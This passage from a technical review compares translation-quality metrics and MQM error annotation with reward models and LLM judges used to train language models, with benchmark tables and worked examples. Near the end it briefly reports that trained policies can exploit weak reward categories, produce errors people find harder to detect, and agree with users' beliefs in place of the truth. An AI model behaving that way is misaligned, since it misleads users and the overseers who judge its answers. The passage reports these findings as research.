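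Frick and colleagues also compared ways to combine a reward model's scores across categories such as mathematics, coding and easy prompts. They put the scores on a common scale and took either a low quantile, which is close to the worst category's score, or a higher one. Suppose one reward model scores 1, 1 and −2 in three categories and another scores 0 in all three. Their averages are equal, but a low quantile reflects the first model's serious weakness in the third category. Low quantiles predicted the trained policies' scores better than higher ones for nearly every measure, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80.

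Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak category during training. With DPO, the reason may be simpler. If the reward model judges a category badly, many of the training pairs in that category will have the wrong answer marked as chosen. The finding resembles a problem in translation, where good average results hid output in the wrong Arabic dialect or the wrong script.

Nine models are too few for precise conclusions. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures, categories and quantiles, so the best combination probably looks better than it would on new reward models. The negative correlation for RewardBench may partly reflect their choice of nine popular models that all had high RewardBench scores. Within such a narrow range, small differences in score can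 easily rank models in the wrong order. Some of the PPE researchers also helped develop the two most successful reward models, both called Athene, and these two models could account for much of the correlation.

*RewardBench 2* tested more reward models and two ways of using them. For best-of-n selection, a language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on these tests.

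The results for reinforcement learning were much less clear. The researchers used the PPO algorithm to train the same starting policy with 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60. Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy, because the researchers had built them on a different language model from the policy or trained them on different prompts. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

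*RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model and apply it to their own base model. Its PPO results may also hide some differences between reward models, because the researchers reported the best intermediate version of each policy. A reward model that first improves a policy and then ruins it would still get a good result.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

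*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this gap mathematically. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy-gradient algorithm also uses the size of the differences between them. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, the algorithm has little to learn from.

Suppose a policy writes answer A half the time, answer B half the time, and answer C almost never. A is the best and C the worst. One reward model gives A 0.51, B 0.50 and C −1, which is the right order. Another gives A 0.9, B 0.1 and C 1, so it ranks the worst answer first. If p is the probability of A, the policy's average reward initially changes at the rate

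p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

as training shifts the policy from B to A. The rate is 0.0025 for the first reward model and 0.2 for the second. The policy therefore improves 80 times as fast with the less accurate one, at least until it starts to write C.

Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs for a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

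(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time by a factor of 10. The result holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. For best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores, such a model is always optimal.

To test the theory, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human preferences. They trained five smaller reward models on its labels, varying the share of training answers that came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying the scores by ten would have raised the variance without changing anything important.

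| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on none of the policy's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

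The policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, improved much more slowly with the perfectly ordered but compressed scores than with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

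The negative correlation comes largely from including the compressed reward, which is perfectly accurate but which the researchers designed to make learning slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and the true reward sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more the longer a developer trains.

The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores separately for each prompt, as the popular algorithm GRPO normally does. This should help when the small differences in score are correct, but it also magnifies noise when the answers are equally good. Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory also hold with GRPO.

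They also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, which a universal ranking can't capture. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward. This dependence on the policy may also help explain the failures in *RewardBench 2*, if a reward model built on an unrelated language model separates the policy's typical answers poorly.

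Pairwise Difference Pearson, WMT's newer segment-level measure, comes closer to measuring what matters for training, because a reward model that compresses the gaps between good answers would usually score lower on it. But WMT calculates it on the competing systems' outputs. To predict how well a reward model will train a particular policy, a developer would have to calculate the measure on that policy's answers, which requires new human scores.

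### Metrics and judges on each other's benchmarks

Gehrmann tested whether the two research communities could learn from each other by running each field's evaluators on the other's benchmarks. The first test used a multilingual version of RewardBench in which evaluators choose the better of two translations. Its creators had concluded that the hard pairs needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried a translation metric. Gehrmann ran COMETKiwi, a 2022 QE model with 550 million parameters. The table shows percent accuracy on the hard pairs.

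| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

COMETKiwi scored highest only from English to Chinese. It was close to the best from English to German but far behind in both directions into English, and its average of 68 was below GPT-4o's 72. Every score is a whole number, so there were probably 100 pairs per direction. If so, its 6-point lead into Chinese could easily be chance, but its 18-point deficit from Chinese probably isn't.

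The result still shows that such comparisons should include a small, old metric as a baseline. It doesn't show that metrics beat reward models, because the two systems it was compared with were both prompted language models. Newer judges are also well ahead of COMETKiwi in WMT's 2026 results.

Gehrmann's second test used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgments of summaries in several languages. The task was to decide whether the source article supports everything in a summary. A dedicated metric, fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's training data, correlated at 0.59 with the human answers. The best prompted language model reached 0.50, even after Gehrmann adjusted the prompt on validation data.

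The comparison favours the metric. It was trained on judgments of the same kind, while the language models got only the annotators' instructions. The language models also had to answer yes or no, whereas a trained metric can give uncertain cases an intermediate score, which usually improves its correlation. Gehrmann used 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples because some articles were unavailable. The results don't include an accuracy for the dedicated metric, so its correlation may come from the original study and the full test set.

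The human labels are another limitation. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human annotators did so 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features. It could also mean that both models apply the instructions more consistently than the annotators did. Gehrmann concludes that it is unclear whether LLM judges have caught up with dedicated metrics on this task.

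### Ranking systems and ranking answers

Many developers use LLM judges to decide which of two language models is better, so the judges also need system-level tests. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges score the answers of 63 language models to 500 difficult prompts. Eight judges were reward models, and the other 40 were ten language models, each prompted to judge in four different ways. The researchers compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena.

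The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B with a five-point verbal scale, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about nine in ten pairs of models as people did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. Most LLM judges ranked models better when they scored each answer alone than when they compared it with a fixed model's answer, even though many researchers recommend comparisons.

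Gera and colleagues found two traits that help explain how well a judge ranks models. The first is exaggerating the differences between models. Where people preferred one model in about 80% of comparisons, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it in more than 90%. Judges with this trait tended to rank models better (a correlation of 0.55). The second is consistently overrating or underrating particular models, and judges with this trait tended to rank models worse (−0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Its developers probably trained it with a reward model, so this may be a case of metric interference, though the study didn't test that.

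The human votes in *JuStRank* were for different prompts from the ones the judges saw, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 63 models also varied widely in quality, which can raise the correlation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns of this effect for judges of search results. In *The Progress Illusion* (2025), Xu, Gaur and colleagues therefore tested judges on pairs of systems of similar ability, which is closer to how developers use judges.

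*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reporting a judge's agreement with people on single answers alongside its system-level results. WMT's organizers did this when they extended their methods beyond translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how they asked people and LLM judges to score open-ended answers and summaries from 1 to 7, using the same instructions. They measured pairwise accuracy for systems and accuracy with ties for answers to the same prompt.

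| Judge | Open-ended: systems | Open-ended: answers | Summaries: systems | Summaries: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

As in translation, GPT-4.1 ranks systems extremely well but agrees only modestly with people on single answers. Easy pairs can't fully explain the system-level result. For open-ended answers, ten of the sixteen systems had human averages between 5.87 and 6.13. A judge that ordered every pair among these ten wrongly and every other pair correctly would score only 0.63, so GPT-4.1 must have ordered most of the close pairs correctly too.

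Ties probably lowered some of the answer-level figures. On summaries, GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the outputs of between four and nine systems.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested newer judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine language models. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie unless the judge picked the same answer both times. The table shows how well each judge agreed with users on individual comparisons (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and on the ranking of the nine models (Kendall's tau).

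| Judge | Single comparisons | Ranking | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 22% |

Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would remain stable despite low agreement on single comparisons, but the results didn't support this. The low agreement is partly due to the design. The study left out comparisons that users had called a tie, so a judge's tie could never match the human vote. Each comparison also had only one vote, and the larger Claude models may have disagreed with some votes for good reasons.

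More data helped only some judges. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts to agree reliably with the overall human preference on 22 of 23 pairs of models, while it took 50 or more human votes to do so on eight of the pairs. But even with up to 100 verdicts, Opus did not agree reliably on 8 pairs, and Luna did not on 16. This fits the distinction Wei and Jia made between noise and bias in translation metrics.

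Getting the same result from a second company's judge was a weak check. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's mistakes, but only eight pairs still had a conclusion.

### Ties and close calls in reward-model tests

Reward-model benchmarks already group answers by prompt, which is the main correction Perrella and colleagues wanted for translation. They rarely pool answers to different prompts, though Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's 2026 experiments showed why pooling matters for filtering data. They apparently don't use tie calibration or soft pairwise accuracy yet.

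*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which tests automatic scores for long answers, uses the closest recent method to WMT's tie calibration. It also treats scores that differ by less than a threshold as equal, but it sets the threshold so that scores tie as often as people call a tie. If people call 10% of comparisons ties, the 10% of pairs with the smallest score differences become ties. WMT instead picks the threshold that makes the metric most accurate, which gives the metric more opportunity to benefit from chance patterns in the test data.

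PPE could use either method on the tied votes it now leaves out. A fair test would set the threshold on half of the votes and measure accuracy on the other half. This would show whether a reward model can recognize when two answers are equally good. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests this only for short questions with a known set of right answers.

To avoid rewarding lucky guesses when comparing systems, Han and Kim checked conclusions only on the 23 of 33 pairs where the human votes showed a significant difference. Soft pairwise accuracy would keep all 33 pairs and also penalize a judge for being confident about a close one. That would suit a developer choosing between two versions of the same policy, where the correct answer is often that the votes don't yet show which is better.

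## Applying error annotation to open-ended tasks

A preference between two answers doesn't identify which words made one of them worse. Translation annotators have marked individual errors for years, and some developers now train translation models on error marks generated automatically. Language-model developers have tried something similar with rubrics, which list separate criteria for an answer. Whether these more detailed judgments can replace an overall preference depends on how reliably people or models find errors, and on whether the task has errors that most people would recognize.

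### A reward for each word

Suppose a policy translates the Italian sentence about the postponed meeting as "Thursday's meeting has been cancelled because the director is ill." With one score for the whole sentence, a basic policy-gradient algorithm raises or lowers the probability of all ten words together. It can identify "cancelled" as the error only by comparing many samples.

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, give each word its own reward. They use xCOMET, which predicts error spans and their severities as well as an overall score. A severity map turns each severity into a number, and every word in a span gets that number. In its simplest form, the update is then

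Σₜ rₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is the reward for token t. The main experiments apply the same idea to the more stable algorithm PPO.

The table shows results for Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, on WMT's 2024 English-to-German test. The third row is the most useful comparison because its reward uses the same predicted spans but averages them into one number per sentence.

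| Training | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human translations | 72.2 | 69.2 | 45.1 |
| Then xCOMET's overall score | 72.7 | 70.6 | 45.6 |
| Then one score computed from the spans | 72.4 | 70.6 | 45.6 |
| Then a reward for each word | 74.7 | 71.8 | 46.9 |

The gain on COMET-22 may be inflated because that metric is closely related to xCOMET, but BLEU also rose. The human ratings are less clear. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations by a smaller model, NLLB. Their average scores out of 100 were 59.4 for fine-tuning alone, 62.2 for the sentence-level reward and 61.5 for the word-level reward. In a second test, which used Tower and included much longer texts, the word-level reward got 82.6 and the sentence-level reward 80.3. The advantage was larger for longer sources, as one would expect if the method helps the policy locate its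 mistakes. That is encouraging for assistants, whose answers are often longer than a translated sentence.

### Weights that suit training

The standard MQM weights did not work well as rewards. Ramos and colleagues compared five severity maps on English-to-French translation, where fine-tuning alone had reached 86.0 on COMET-22.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
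| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| MQM weights in reverse | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.2 |
| The researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| Their own in reverse | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |

All five maps give correct words the highest reward, including the two "reversed" ones. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the rewards should change gradually from one severity to the next. But the maps also differ in how they reward length. Under the MQM map, an empty translation contains no errors and gets 0, the same as a perfect one. Under the researchers' own map, a perfect ten-word translation gets 80, and two unnecessary words would raise this to 96 if xCOMET didn't mark them as errors. The researchers report that PPO's limit on the size of each update reduces this bias. Length can't explain the whole table, because the best and worst maps both reward extra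 words.

Applying a penalty to each word also makes longer errors count for more. An MQM annotator deducts 5 points for a major error whether it covers one word or five, while the MQM map here would deduct 25 for the five-word error. A developer who uses MQM in training therefore has to choose the weights again, preferably by having people rate the resulting policies. This experiment evaluated the maps only with automatic scores.

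The English to French chrF scores look wrong. They were about 60 with every severity map, compared with 67.6 after fine-tuning alone. Even the MQM map, which changed all the other metrics by less than 0.2 points, apparently lowered chrF by seven points. The researchers suggest that training favoured token-level features over character-level accuracy, but a difference in how they calculated chrF seems a more likely cause.

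### Automatic MQM in a production recipe

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes translation models that Google built by fine-tuning Gemma 3 and then applying reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards, including some based on error spans. One reward came from AutoMQM, a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on human MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023. AutoMQM marks errors using only the source and the translation, and Google converted these marks into token-level rewards with the standard MQM weights. Another reward came from an LLM judge, which marked passages that a native speaker would not have written, unless the source was equally unnatural.

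The other three rewards scored the whole output: MetricX-24 without references, chrF against machine-generated references, and a general reward model for tasks such as reasoning and following instructions. Training gave each token equal credit from these scores, then added the credit or blame from the error spans. A good translation with one bad word could earn credit overall while the bad word lost some.

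Professional translators used MQM to compare the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma with the Gemma 3 model of the same size. TranslateGemma had the lower penalty in seven of ten language pairs, including English to Marathi (3.1 against 4.7) and English to Swahili (4.2 against 5.2). The two models were about level for the two pairs into German. From Japanese to English, TranslateGemma was worse (13.4 against 11.6) because it mistranslated more names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds.

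The human evaluation supports the recipe as a whole, but it can't show what the error spans contributed, because the report has no version trained without them and the comparison also includes the effect of fine-tuning. Automatic scores would not settle this either, because MetricX was used both to select the training data and as a reward. For English to German, the MetricX score improved from 1.63 to 1.19 on one test set, while the human penalty on another was 2.2 for Gemma 3 and 2.3 for TranslateGemma.

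### How well models find errors

WMT's 2025 competition tested how closely automatic error marks match human ones. GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model, had the highest average character-based F1 among the entries, at 13.5%. The two sizes of xCOMET reached 12.1% and 12.6%, even with a reference translation.

A second human annotator did much better, though the published average of 47.5% overstates the gap. The results Lavie and colleagues give for the 14 language pairs average only 40.0%, and four of those pairs included many translations that annotators marked as wrong almost from beginning to end, which makes agreement easy. On the other ten pairs, the second annotator averaged 27% and GemSpanEval averaged 10%. From English to Japanese, the second annotator scored 12.0%, and AIP, a system that prompts OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 10.1%.

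Some of xCOMET's false alarms may be real errors, since the second annotation pass in *MQM Re-Annotation* mostly found errors that the first had missed. Scattered mistakes in its error marks would also partly cancel out during training, as they do with noisy scores. This may explain how such an inaccurate detector could improve a policy.

The competition's scoring adds to the uncertainty. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object that counting characters gives long errors more weight, although MQM and ESA treat each span as one error. Their alternative calculates the overlap for each matched pair of spans and averages over spans. On the MQM-annotated part of the 2025 data, this method moved one AIP entry from twelfth place to sixth among 13 systems.

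Averaging over segments can cause a bigger distortion. A detector that marks nothing gets a perfect score on every translation without errors. In WMT's 2024 English-to-Spanish data, 77% of translations had no errors, so this detector would average 77%. One version of AutoLQA, a fine-tuned GPT model, ranked first of 13 when Perrella and colleagues averaged over segments, and last when they averaged over all the spans in the test set. WMT chose to average over spans for 2026.

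A list of errors also doesn't automatically give a good overall score, as the test of ESA showed. For 2026, WMT planned to score translations by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A translation with one major error ("cancelled") and two minor ones (an awkward phrase and a misspelling) would get 85, although a reader who missed the meeting's new date might rate it far lower. The formula would give 90 to a translation with one major error covering the whole segment, so the organizers added an exception that gives it 0.

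### Rubrics and MQM categories

Language-model developers have also looked for more specific rewards. Ramos and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2023) on training with several objectives, and other papers that reward individual tokens. Gehrmann, citing Gunjal and colleagues (2025), describes rubric rewards as a popular approach. With these, a reward model scores an answer on separate criteria instead of giving a general preference. According to Gehrmann, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes both prompted rubric scoring and learned reward models as instrumental in the models' later training. This shows that a leading developer found rubrics useful, but not how much they added to the learned reward models.

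Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace a ten-year-old boiler. A rubric might give 3 points for comparing the costs, 3 for estimating how long a repaired boiler would last, 2 for recommending a safety inspection, and 1 for staying under 200 words. An answer that leaves out only the inspection gets 7 out of 9.

An MQM category such as "mistranslation" applies to every translation, while these criteria apply to one request. An MQM annotator also marks whatever is wrong with the output, including errors nobody anticipated, whereas a judge with a rubric checks the answer against a list of what it should contain. An answer that recommends blocking an air vent could meet all four boiler criteria and get full marks, unless the rubric also has a general criterion for harmful or false statements.

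Rubrics are better suited to finding what is missing. An omission leaves no words to highlight, so WMT's 2026 format records it in a separate field for the whole segment. Free-form remarks can record omissions too. In one example from Sindhujan and colleagues, a Malayalam translation said train tickets would cost more but left out that this applied only to air-conditioned and first-class travel. Two annotators named the missing phrase, and the third wrote only that some parts were missing. Missing information is often the main fault in an assistant's response, as when advice omits an important warning.

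TransRubric, the Tencent judge, brings the idea back to translation. Its general rubric covers error types such as completeness, accuracy, terminology and instruction following, so it is closer to MQM than to the boiler example. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) detects error spans using MQM rubrics specific to each case.

As noted earlier, the rubric barely improved agreement with people on single translations, and TransRubric was slightly worse at ranking systems than the same underlying model in the official competition (0.920 against 0.924). But its list of errors is useful for diagnosis. *Hy-MT3* compares Tencent's new 30-billion-parameter translation model with its predecessor on 5,000 texts from real use. The average score rose from 83.6 to 91.3. The share of outputs with omissions or additions fell from 21.2% to 5.5%, but the share with mistranslations fell only from 56.0% to 31.8%. A single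 preference score would not have shown that mistranslation was the larger remaining problem. However, these counts come from one judge, and *Hy-MT3* reports using TransRubric for evaluation, so it provides no evidence about rubrics as rewards.

### What a source text settles

Every translation task comes with a source text, which works like a detailed rubric. A translation of the Italian sentence must mention a meeting, Thursday, a postponement, a director and an illness. Translators can disagree about style, but a translation that says the meeting was cancelled is wrong. Annotators can count errors because the source determines what a translation must say. Professional translators also share training and conventions about what counts as correct, although they still disagree on where many errors begin and how serious they are.

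The boiler question doesn't determine its answer in this way. One good answer might recommend a repair and another a replacement, depending on what each assumes about the user's budget. Marking the difference as an error would penalize a legitimate choice. Someone has to write down what a good answer requires, which partly reflects their judgment. Gehrmann points out that researchers define even the "hallucination rate", a measure of how often a model makes things up, in very different ways.

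Disagreement between raters also means something different in open-ended tasks. Gehrmann cites studies in which raters' cultures and life experiences led to drastically different preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. Giving everyone the short answer is right if the split comes from careless reading, but if 40% of users really want more detail, it fails them every time. A Bradley-Terry model learns the same score difference in both cases, log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and a policy that fully maximizes the reward will always choose the short answer.

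A developer can distinguish careless raters from those with stable but differing tastes by having the same people judge the same answers again. Careless raters would change their choices more often. Translation researchers already collect repeated ratings, but mainly to measure how inconsistent their annotators are. An assistant's reward model should also preserve stable disagreement between raters, for example by taking the user's stated preference as part of its input.

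Raters may also approve of a confident false answer that they can't check. If 30% of raters notice the mistake and the rest prefer the false answer, it wins 70% of the comparisons, and training on those comparisons rewards the mistake. Asking raters to highlight errors wouldn't help much, because most of them don't see the mistake.

Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse. Gehrmann cites a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues (not the one on reward-model accuracy), which found that it may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. Gehrmann also cites evidence that models learn to agree with users' beliefs instead of answering truthfully. Experts would probably catch more of these errors, as they did in translation, but experts who can judge long answers are hard to hire.

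Rubrics could make better use of the experts who are available. A heating engineer could write criteria once for the safety advice in answers about boilers, and a judge with no special knowledge could then check thousands of sampled answers against them. Translation has no close equivalent, because an MQM annotator needs to understand both languages for every segment. The rubric would still miss dangerous advice the engineer did not foresee, so experts would also need to read some of the trained policy's answers.

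### Shared methods and separate models

These differences affect how far the two research communities should merge. Gehrmann wants them to share methods for collecting judgments, handling ties, testing agreement on single outputs and finding spurious correlations. The MetaMetrics method has scored highly both in WMT's metrics competition and on RewardBench, but with a different model for each. That fits Gehrmann's position that a good method can serve both fields even if no single model does.

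Gehrmann would keep the models themselves separate, partly because each reward model depends on its company's policies. One company might want its assistant to state the usual dose of a medicine, and another might want it to refer the user to a pharmacist. Each company's reward model would be right for its own product, but a public benchmark with one correct answer would mark one of them wrong. Gehrmann therefore questions the value of general benchmarks for reward models and warns that companies may not publish their best methods, because the methods are too closely tied to internal policies.

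The objection applies to some judgments more than others. A company's policy can determine whether its assistant should state a dose, but not whether the dose is correct. Separate criteria would let researchers test the factual part on a shared benchmark while each company tested the policy part against its own rules. Gehrmann also calls for public standards and transparency about these rules, especially when a model is used to judge what is offensive or undesirable. A single preference score makes this difficult because it doesn't show whether a response scored low for a false claim or a breach of policy.

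Translation has similar local rules. A game publisher may insist on its own names for weapons, and WMT gives translators and raters instructions about style and formality. TransRubric includes such instructions in its input and has an error type for ignoring them. But these rules leave most of the translation task unchanged, whereas an assistant's policies can determine whether it should answer.

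Gehrmann also warns against a "monoculture", in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimizes. Even if a field shared all its methods, it would need several independently built evaluators.

### Answers that a program can check

Another reply is that learned rewards matter less now that developers can train on answers a program can check. The program can compare the policy's result with the known one in mathematics, or run tests on code. Gehrmann accepts that reward models are less central in such tasks. When a model judges the answer, it mostly has to decide whether two expressions match. This training has also produced reasoning skills that carry over to other tasks, so Gehrmann calls it a possible alternative or parallel path.

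In translation, however, programs mostly check format. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) adapts a recipe that became popular for mathematics. The policy receives a reward for quality only if its response passes a rule-based format check. The quality reward is BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum. BLEU is a fixed formula, but even it can't verify that a translation is correct. The recipe therefore still depends on the kinds of metric used in earlier reinforcement learning for translation.

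The language check that Liu and colleagues added to their reward has a similar limit, since it can't distinguish a good Chinese translation from an unrelated Chinese sentence.

Tencent's work on video games shows how much such checks can miss. For example, a translation must preserve codes that the game later replaces with a player's name, and a damaged code can break the game. A program could find most such damage and could compare terms with a glossary. *Hy-MT3* reports a human evaluation in which the largest Hy-MT3 model made four kinds of error (wrong language, damaged codes, damaged formatting tags and wrong terms) in at most 0.24% of samples each. The model's overall rating was 89.6, apparently out of 100. Errors this rare can't explain a loss of about ten points, so most of what the raters disliked must have been something else, such as unnatural wording.

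The argument from checkable rewards is strong for mathematics problems with known results and for code with thorough tests. It is weaker when the tests cover only part of what the user wants, as when code must also be easy to maintain. For translation, summaries and advice, programs can enforce length limits, formats and required terms, but a person or a model still has to judge the meaning. A rubric can combine both, for example by having a program check a 200-word limit and a judge assess a cost comparison.

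Open-ended tasks may need less reward-model training when skills carry over from checkable tasks. But a developer can't assume that training a policy on mathematics improves its advice about boilers. To find out, the developer needs people, or a metric tested against human judgments, to evaluate the advice.
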